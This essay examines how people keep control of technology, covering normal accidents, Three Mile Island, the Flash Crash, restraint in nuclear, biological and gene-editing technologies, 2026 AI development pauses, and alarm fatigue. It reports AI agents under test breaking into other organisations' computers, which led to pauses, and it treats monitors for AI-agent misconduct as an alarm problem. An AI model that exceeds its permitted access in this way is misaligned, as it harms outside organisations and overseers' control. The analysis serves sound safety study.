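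Even a machine that is slow by ordinary standards can do harm before its owner realizes he should stop it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize output, when its owner wanted profit. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener feared a similar mistake in war, where a machine trained on war games might learn to win on points while sacrificing the country. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they must be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

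The checkers program is weaker evidence than Wiener thought. He said that such machines escape the completely effective control of their makers, but this programmer wanted a strong player and got one, and he could end the game whenever he liked. A programmer who can't predict a machine's moves has lost control only if some of those moves could defeat his purpose.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow described two properties of systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has *tight coupling* if each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few ways to substitute one part or procedure for another.

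A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait until next term. Perrow put dams in the opposite corner of his chart, as simple but tightly coupled systems. Water escapes at once if the wall fails, but a dam has few parts, and engineers understand how they interact. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in a way nobody anticipated and spread before anyone has understood them. Perrow called the result a *normal accident*. He meant that the structure of the system makes some accidents unavoidable, however careful its operators are, not that they are frequent.

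One likely reason designers cannot check everything is the number of ways parts can combine. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a power station has many thousands of parts.

Perrow also thought that no organisation could meet the demands of both complexity and tight coupling. Tight coupling leaves operators no time to deliberate, so they need to follow a drilled procedure exactly, but complexity can produce failures that nobody has seen before, which require freedom to improvise.

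Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact with the rest of the system. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Backups are also less independent than they look. If each of two emergency water lines fails once in 100 times, independently of the other, both fail once in 10,000. But if maintenance crews service both lines in the same job and leave both shut once in 1,000 times, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 900. Adding a third line serviced by the same crew would hardly change that figure.

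People may also use a safety device to take more risk. Perrow noted that ships' captains with radar went faster in fog.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory while studying the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for a presidential commission. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but a crew had left the valves on both emergency lines closed after a test two days earlier, and a maintenance tag hid one of the warning lights.

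The reactor grew hotter, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The reactor then shut itself down, and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Its light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed. All this took thirteen seconds by Perrow's count.

Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Other emergency pumps began to replace it automatically, but the operators had no gauge for the water in the reactor, only for the water in a connected tank, where steam in the reactor was pushing the level up. Trained to fear an overfull tank, they cut back the emergency water. Meanwhile more than a hundred alarms went off. About half of the reactor core melted, although the building kept in nearly all of the radiation.

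These events fit Perrow's theory well. Each of the early failures was minor, and the operators made their worst mistake because they were following their training. But the accident was less surprising than he suggested. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then warned colleagues that operators needed new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that competent management could have prevented the accident.

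Perrow could reply that some other combination of failures would eventually have caused an accident. That may be true, but then no prevented accident could count against his theory. He also accepted that the theory covered few of the worst disasters, and later classed the gas leak at Bhopal and the explosion at Chernobyl as more ordinary failures.

### Organisations that rarely fail

From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. On American aircraft carriers, crews that included many people aged about twenty landed jets on a moving deck, often within a minute or two of each other. Routine work followed the chain of command, but when the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor could stop a landing.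 This directly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the same crew followed drilled procedures at one moment and improvised at another.

These *high-reliability organisations* also rewarded people for reporting mistakes. On the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

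A good record is limited evidence that an organisation is safe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of having none in thirty years is about 74 per cent. The Berkeley group also studied air traffic control, but the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues explained its good record differently. Controllers keep wide gaps between aircraft and can hold them on the ground when the sky is crowded, which makes the system loosely coupled. This slack may therefore contribute as much to safety as the controllers' skill does.

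The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons as a hard test for Perrow's theory, because none had ever exploded by accident. In the archives he found a long series of near misses, including false warnings of attack.

One of his cases involved a bomber that the Air Force kept circling near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, in the 1960s as a safety measure. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had failed. In January 1968, cushions stowed near a heating vent caught fire, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. There was no nuclear explosion. But if the aircraft had hit the base and a bomb had gone off, the radar and the bomber would have fallen silent together, which is what a Soviet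 attack would have looked like.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He added that officers often hid mistakes or explained them away, so the organisation learned less from them than the Berkeley studies suggest. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how some organisations achieve very good results and had never claimed that any could rule out accidents. On that reading, the theories conflict less than their supporters often imply, and neither gives a probability that a council or ministry could use.

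### Accidents as failures of control

Perrow concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that designers had more options. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats an accident as a failure to keep a whole system, including its managers and regulators, within safe limits. Her requirements for a controller, as Dobbe explains them in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), are much like those of Chin and colleagues. They include a way to observe the system and an adequate model of it, but she adds that the controller's goals must include the safety limits.

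The operators at Three Mile Island wanted to keep the reactor cool, and they had a second valve that could have stopped the leak. But they could not see the water level in the reactor, and they misunderstood what the level in the tank meant. This account of the accident suggests specific repairs, and American regulators later required power stations to show the real position of relief valves and to install better instruments for detecting a loss of cooling.

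Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety, because parts that work as designed can still contribute to accidents. The panel light at Three Mile Island worked as its designers intended, as did the Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed aircraft into dives after a false sensor reading. Because she defines a hazard as a state the system should never enter, designers do not have to foresee every way the system could enter it. They can guard against the fuel having too little water even if they have not examined all 161,700 combinations of three parts. But someone must still detect that state and correct it in time, so Wiener's problem remains.

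Dobbe applies this approach to AI and argues that developers cannot make an AI system safe by improving the model alone. His examples include a 2016 crash in Florida that killed a Tesla driver after neither he nor the car's Autopilot braked for a truck crossing the road. American investigators found that Autopilot could not recognise a crossing truck, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Designers could improve the vision software, but they could also restrict Autopilot to roads without cross traffic.

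The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018 is a clearer case of designers removing the time to intervene. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path each time. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second because Uber wanted to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The alarm reached the human operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 11 feet away and travelling at 39 miles an hour.

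The operator had spent much of the drive looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, a task they do badly. But Uber's engineers, who relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, had also delayed the alarm. It sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive operator to respond.

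### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in just over half an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from their official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The report concentrates on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies.

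| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them as the price falls |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to under 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
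| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The fund's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. This rule normally keeps a big seller from swamping the market. That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing many of the same contracts back and forth. Volume rose without any increase in the number of buyers who would hold the contracts, so the program sold faster. The fund wanted to sell without disturbing the market, but the purpose it gave the program was, in Wiener's terms, an imitation of that aim.

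Someone at the fund could presumably have stopped the program during those thirteen minutes, though according to the regulators it ran until about 2:51. But other traders could see only falling prices and did not know that one seller's program was causing much of the pressure. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the steepest part of the fall, 5 per cent, took only four and a half minutes.

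Many firms had programs that stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether the data were wrong or a disaster had happened that they had not yet heard about. Stopping was a sensible way for each firm to protect itself, but together the firms removed the buyers the market needed and made it less safe, a pattern Perrow would have recognised. Some of the remaining offers were placeholders that dealers had never expected anyone to accept, with prices that ranged from a penny to $100,000, according to the trade association SIFMA (2020).

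### What a five-second pause can do

During the exchange's five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but IFM (2011) explains that no order could go through. The pause was far too short for anyone to investigate the fall, but it gave new offers to buy time to arrive before the next sale. The E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent between 2:32 and the pause, and it rose 6.4 per cent in the 23 minutes afterwards.

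CME Group, which runs the exchange, pointed out that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. The company had an interest in praising its safeguard, but the regulators' timings match its account. The timings don't prove that the pause caused the recovery, because the exchange's software paused trading when there were hardly any buyers left, and prices may tend to rebound from such a point anyway.

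People also disagree about what started the crash. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the business, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These disputes matter less for the pause, which would work the same way whatever had made the buyers withdraw.

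Kirilenko and colleagues recommended short trading pauses with a coordinated reopening rather than taxes on fast trading. The SEC announced a proposal for a five-minute pause in trading any share in the index that moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes. Later rules blocked trades outside a band around the recent average price and, according to SIFMA, required dealers to keep their quotes reasonably close to the market price.

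A badly designed trading halt can set off a rush to sell. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for fifteen minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors seem to have hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities suspended the rule within its first week.

Speed is therefore partly a design choice, though usually not one that a single firm can make. A trader who slows down alone loses business to faster rivals, as in the race between the two makers of dam gates, but an exchange can slow everyone at once. A pause also works in trading because a share sale can wait five seconds without harm. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat for days, so the operators could not pause the process while they worked out what was wrong.

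## Can societies refuse or delay a technology that brings an advantage?

A stock exchange can pause trading for everyone because it runs the market, but nobody has that authority over the world's laboratories. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can delay a very useful technology but never refuse it. Dafoe expects rivals to punish whoever refuses, while a cultural determinist expects refusals wherever enough people, or powerful enough people, object. The historical record can help decide between these views, but only if we distinguish inventing a technology from using it.

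### What simultaneous invention proves

In 1922 Ogburn, the sociologist of cultural lag, and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Their list is the best-known evidence for technological inevitability. Barnett and colleagues give the example of the modern process for making aluminium. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered it in 1886, so the world would have had it that year even if Hall had died young.

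The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases *multiples*. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Henry Cavendish's work is one of Merton's better examples, because many of Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died and other scientists later made them again.

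Merton was more cautious about the word "inevitable" than some who quote him. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. If each laboratory working on a problem has a 10 per cent chance of solving it within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent with twenty laboratories but only 19 per cent with two. Merton was warning funders against saving money by paying for only one team per problem. By the same arithmetic, a government that wanted to slow a technology down could do so by reducing the number of teams working on it.

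A list of multiples also doesn't show how common they are, because nobody compiled it by sampling inventions in general. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that come closer to such a sample. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein models in a shared database before publication, and 2.9 per cent of those proteins involved independent discoveries. At the American patent office, disputes over who had invented something first affected about 0.02 per cent of patents.

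These rates leave a lot to chance. If a scientist abandons an idea and somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, it will more likely than not still be unpublished after twenty years. But Clancy also finds that ideas attract many more researchers when people can see in advance that they will matter. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after twenty years falls to 12 per cent. The true yearly chances could be higher, because people who read about a discovery stop trying to make it themselves. The determinists are therefore probably right that somebody will fairly soon make the inventions that matter most to firms and armies.

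However, Ogburn and Thomas counted an item if two people had thought of it, whether or not anyone used it. Gregor Mendel, for example, published his laws of heredity in 1866, but they had very little influence until other botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Putting a machine into use also takes money, factories and usually permission.

The jet engine, another of Barnett and colleagues' examples, illustrates the difference. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran their first engines in 1937. Whittle had patented his design in 1930, but he let the patent lapse in 1935 because the Air Ministry would not pay the £5 renewal fee. Jet fighters entered service in both countries in 1944, after the war had made governments willing to pay for them. The two countries deployed the jet engine almost as simultaneously as they had invented it, but rivalry explains the timing of deployment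 better than the ripeness of the idea does. To find out whether people can resist pressure from rivals, we have to look at technologies they could have had but did without.

### Four attempts at restraint

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them, such as risks to other people. For each case, the group tries to find out how much value they gave up and why. This definition excludes self-interested restraint, such as a country giving up a weapon for fear that its neighbour will build one too. Such a decision tells us little about whether ethical concerns can overcome a strong incentive.

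The four cases below meet the definition to different degrees.

| Technology | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | Detecting a breach | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large for a threatened state | Protection by a nuclear ally | Fairly good, because the plants are large | Most states refuse, nine have them |
| Biological weapons | Modest for a state with nuclear weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Very poor | American refusal, secret Soviet breach |
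| CFCs | Cheap, stable gases for cooling and sprays | Other gases, at some extra cost | Good, from measurements of the air | Nearly complete withdrawal |
| Heritable genome editing | Small at present | Screening of embryos | Poor | Delay, with one known breach |

Barnett and colleagues choose nuclear weapons as the true test because no other weapon comes close to their power, and they say many countries developed them. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. By the end of the 1970s there were about seven, counting Israel, which has never admitted having the weapons, and India, which had tested a single device. Today there are nine. Kennedy was arguing for a test-ban treaty, which gave him a reason to sound alarming, but his fear was reasonable because Sweden, West Germany,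 Canada, Japan and several other countries had the industry to build a bomb.

Many of the countries that refused got something in return. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and it made South Korea and Taiwan give up secret programmes in the 1970s by threatening to withdraw its support. Few of these states resisted a temptation in AI Impacts' sense. Sweden is a better example because it belonged to no alliance when it abandoned its programme in the 1960s, though it did so partly because the money would buy many aircraft and tanks. South Africa went further and dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, when it no longer faced the threats it had built them to counter.

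Inspectors also helped, because the material for a bomb has to come from a reactor or an enrichment plant, and both are hard to hide. Even so, Iraq concealed much of its programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, so the treaty only delayed its getting one.

Barnett and colleagues are right to the extent that humanity as a whole did not refuse the bomb. But roughly 95 per cent of countries do without a weapon that offers an overwhelming military advantage, and most have done so for more than half a century. Dafoe could plausibly answer that alliances gave many of them the advantage in another way, but governments negotiated those alliances, so they had found a way to change what they needed to do to compete. This restraint may not last, because other governments have noticed that Ukraine handed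 over the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s in exchange for assurances that Russia later broke.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and his advisers worried that biological weapons would mainly help poorer countries that could not afford nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it did not provide for inspectors. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax.

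The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

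As in the race between the two makers of dam gates, the size of the advantage helps to explain why one side kept to the treaty and the other did not. American leaders seem to have thought that germ weapons would add little to what they already had, so the lack of inspectors mattered less to them. Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were worth having, and the treaty was unlikely to expose them. The United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections in 2001, so the convention still depends largely on countries not wanting the weapons very much.

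For decades, manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production, and they later agreed to end it. Production has since fallen by about 99 per cent. People regained control over the use of CFCs long after the technology had spread, which Collingridge would have expected to be slow and expensive.

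Phasing out CFCs cost less than the industry had feared because substitutes became available, but their development depended partly on politics. DuPont, the largest producer, began looking for substitutes in the 1970s, cut back the work around 1980 when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 when a treaty looked probable. The prospect of a ban therefore encouraged the development of these substitutes, as public money did for renewable energy.

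The treaty also gave countries an economic reason to join. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and richer members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Breaches can be detected by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

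Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Most countries with a policy on heritable genome editing forbid it.

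Societies give up little by not editing embryos, because most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can already have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Violations are hard to detect, since the work needs only a laboratory and a fertility clinic. The world learned of the twins because a journalist found the trial documents and He Jiankui posted videos about them. A doctor who wanted secrecy rather than fame might have gone unnoticed. In 2025 at least two American companies announced that they would work towards editing embryos, so it is too early to say that societies have refused the technology.

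Across the four cases, the size of the advantage and the availability of substitutes seem to explain refusal or delay better than good intentions do. That supports Dafoe over the cultural determinists. But governments and firms created some of the substitutes and reduced some of the advantages by promising protection, closing markets to outsiders or paying for conversion. Barnett and colleagues' metaphor of a stream leaves this out, because in it nobody can change the valley the stream follows.

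The cases also differ in how many people or companies had to agree. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a small number of plants produce the material for nuclear bombs. But anyone with a computer could copy encryption software, which the American government failed to restrict in the 1990s.

### The AI pauses of 2026

Advanced AI should be hard to refuse because it is expected to bring a large advantage, and the companies that build it doubt that anything else could provide the same benefits. Yet in 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined these levels and the safeguards that each required.

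On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) released a new version without this commitment. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, the company also told reporters that competition had increased and effective regulation was lacking.

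This is how a firm in the race game reasons when it expects its rival to rush. The argument is sound if the rivals would carry on, but a company that only wanted to protect its sales would say the same thing. The argument also leaves out any influence one company's example might have on the others. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

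The old promise may still have had some effect. GovAI notes that policies of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company can't repeal those laws by withdrawing its promise. However, the laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them, which is much weaker than requiring them to stop.

Within six months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway, as did OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after AI agents the two companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had halted one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended its riskier training environments for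 several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models use tools, pending better safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

These pauses count against the strongest version of the February argument, because both companies stopped parts of their work without waiting for every rival to do the same. But they are weak evidence of restraint. A two-week pause does a leading company little harm, and a company whose software breaks into other people's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. AI Impacts would probably not count a pause that so obviously benefits the company itself. The companies were mainly trying to recover control in operation, as a factory does when it stops a faulty machine, repairs it and restarts it.

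A delay steers a technology when people use it to change what they build next or who may build it. OpenAI's shelved model is the closest example, but the pause will have changed only the release date if OpenAI eventually releases the same model under another name instead of a version that behaves differently.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for more lasting measures. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, following a July open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators,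 and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

Evaluators inside a company don't slow development by themselves. They could make a later agreement easier to keep, because rivals would find out sooner if somebody broke it. The two companies have therefore accepted the least burdensome part of the plan. Changing the pace of development would still require their competitors and at least two governments to take part.

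The American government has shown little interest in regulating that race. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In the race game, it raises the chance of catching a firm that rushes but imposes no fine. Customers or investors might still punish a company that failed an audit, but they may also reward one that gets to market first.

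By early October 2026, the companies had delayed some work and started building ways to check on one another, but nobody had yet agreed to give up a capability they could have had.

### Counting what nobody built

Histories of technology include far more inventions that succeeded than inventions that people declined, partly because a machine leaves more traces than a decision not to make one. This bias affects Barnett and colleagues' examples. It also affects the cases of restraint, which AI Impacts looks for by brainstorming, asking around and searching existing writing. Such a collection can show that restraint happens but, like the list of 1922, not how often.

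Kevin Kelly, who is sympathetic to the idea of inevitability, concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof would require running history several times and getting the same result. Wars and political divisions have created slightly similar conditions by separating groups of researchers. Clancy describes how the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and the share of their citations that went to those colleagues' papers fell by 85 per cent. The two sides' papers drifted further apart in subject each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years, and when contact resumed he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind. These separations were incomplete and lasted a few decades at most, but they suggest that isolated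 groups diverge at least in the details.

A more practical test would start from old forecasts. Researchers could list a hundred technologies that experts in 1960 expected to be feasible and useful within twenty years, using documents of the time to avoid choosing with hindsight. They would then find out what became of each. Suppose 60 came into use, 25 proved impossible or too expensive, and governments or professions blocked the other 15. Excluding the 25 that failed for reasons other than restraint, people refused 15 out of 75, or one in five.

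The researchers would also have to rate each technology's advantage from the same documents. Otherwise they could decide afterwards that the blocked ones had never been worth much, the evasion Drago complained about. If people blocked 14 of the 50 technologies with a small advantage and only 1 of the 25 with a large one, Barnett and colleagues would have good support for their narrower claim. Similar rates would count against it.

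Dates also matter, because a technology that people have blocked for thirty years may still come into use later. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they handle it by comparing survival times with and without a treatment. A similar comparison of how long restricted and unrestricted technologies take to come into use could measure what is described as "only a delay." If the typical delay were two years, restrictions would achieve little, but if it were sixty, most of the people who wanted the restriction would never live with the technology.

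Secrecy would remain a problem even in a careful count. A researcher listing successful refusals in 1985 would probably have included Soviet biological weapons, although the secret programme was already more than ten years old.

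## Do people keep control of systems that warn of danger?

Hardly anyone wants to refuse a system that warns of floods, infections or missiles, and those who adopt one usually keep the right to overrule it. A nurse can dismiss an alarm, and an officer can declare a missile warning false. But this right gives them control of the system in use only if they can tell which warnings to believe before they have to act, which can be difficult even when the system is very accurate.

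### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 99 per cent of the dangerous events and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are true, is about 1 per cent. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 99 times in 100. The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for rare misconduct by AI agents.

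Most detectors produce a score, and somebody chooses how high the score must be to set off an alarm. For our detector, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Dangerous events caught | Dangerous events missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the low threshold creates about 1,680 hours of work, close to a full-time job for a year, while the high threshold creates 25 hours. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 19 more dangerous events, with about 474 extra false alarms for each. The extra checking might be worthwhile if the danger is a bomb on an aircraft, but might not be if it is a stolen bank card.

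Whoever sets a warning system's threshold decides how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid missing a danger, and other people often bear the consequences. A software company that fears blame for missed cases has a reason to set the threshold low, and nurses then have more false alarms to answer. Uber's engineers made the opposite choice when they delayed their test car's emergency braking to avoid false alarms, which put pedestrians at greater risk.

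### Ignoring alarms and obeying them

People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, counted more than 2.5 million alarms from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days. About 187 a day were audible at each bed. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 per cent were false.

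Alarm fatigue is partly a reasonable response to experience. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms had proved true. Someone who did this with our detector at its low threshold would answer 1 per cent of the alarms and catch about one of the 99 real dangers. At the high threshold, she would answer a third of the alarms and catch about 17 of the 50 real dangers. The high threshold would therefore protect more people, unless she could tell some of the false alarms from the true ones.

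*Automation bias* is the opposite mistake, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on its lack of warning, despite other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event that the gauges showed, only 59 per cent of the students with the aid responded correctly, compared with 97 per cent of those without one.

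Experts make this mistake too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. No patient's health depended on the answers, so doctors might be more careful in a clinic, though they would also be busier.

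### Bainbridge's ironies

A system that is nearly always right avoids alarm fatigue but creates other difficulties for the person in charge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they could not automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer works faster and weighs more information than the person can.

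Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, which fades without practice, and an understanding of what the process has been doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge described operators who came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An engineer who takes over a dam's gates in an emergency doesn't have that time. She also needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but her skill is likely to have faded.

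Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would never learn it. Her remedies included having operators control the plant manually for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Plants whose automation rarely fails may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice.

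Not everybody trusts machines too much. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual control.

### Do doctors lose the skill they stop using?

Researchers have recently looked for this loss of skill, often called *deskilling*, among doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

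Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. With samples of this size, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

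Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the screen when AI was helping them look for growths. But their study was observational, and the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which affects how much they find.

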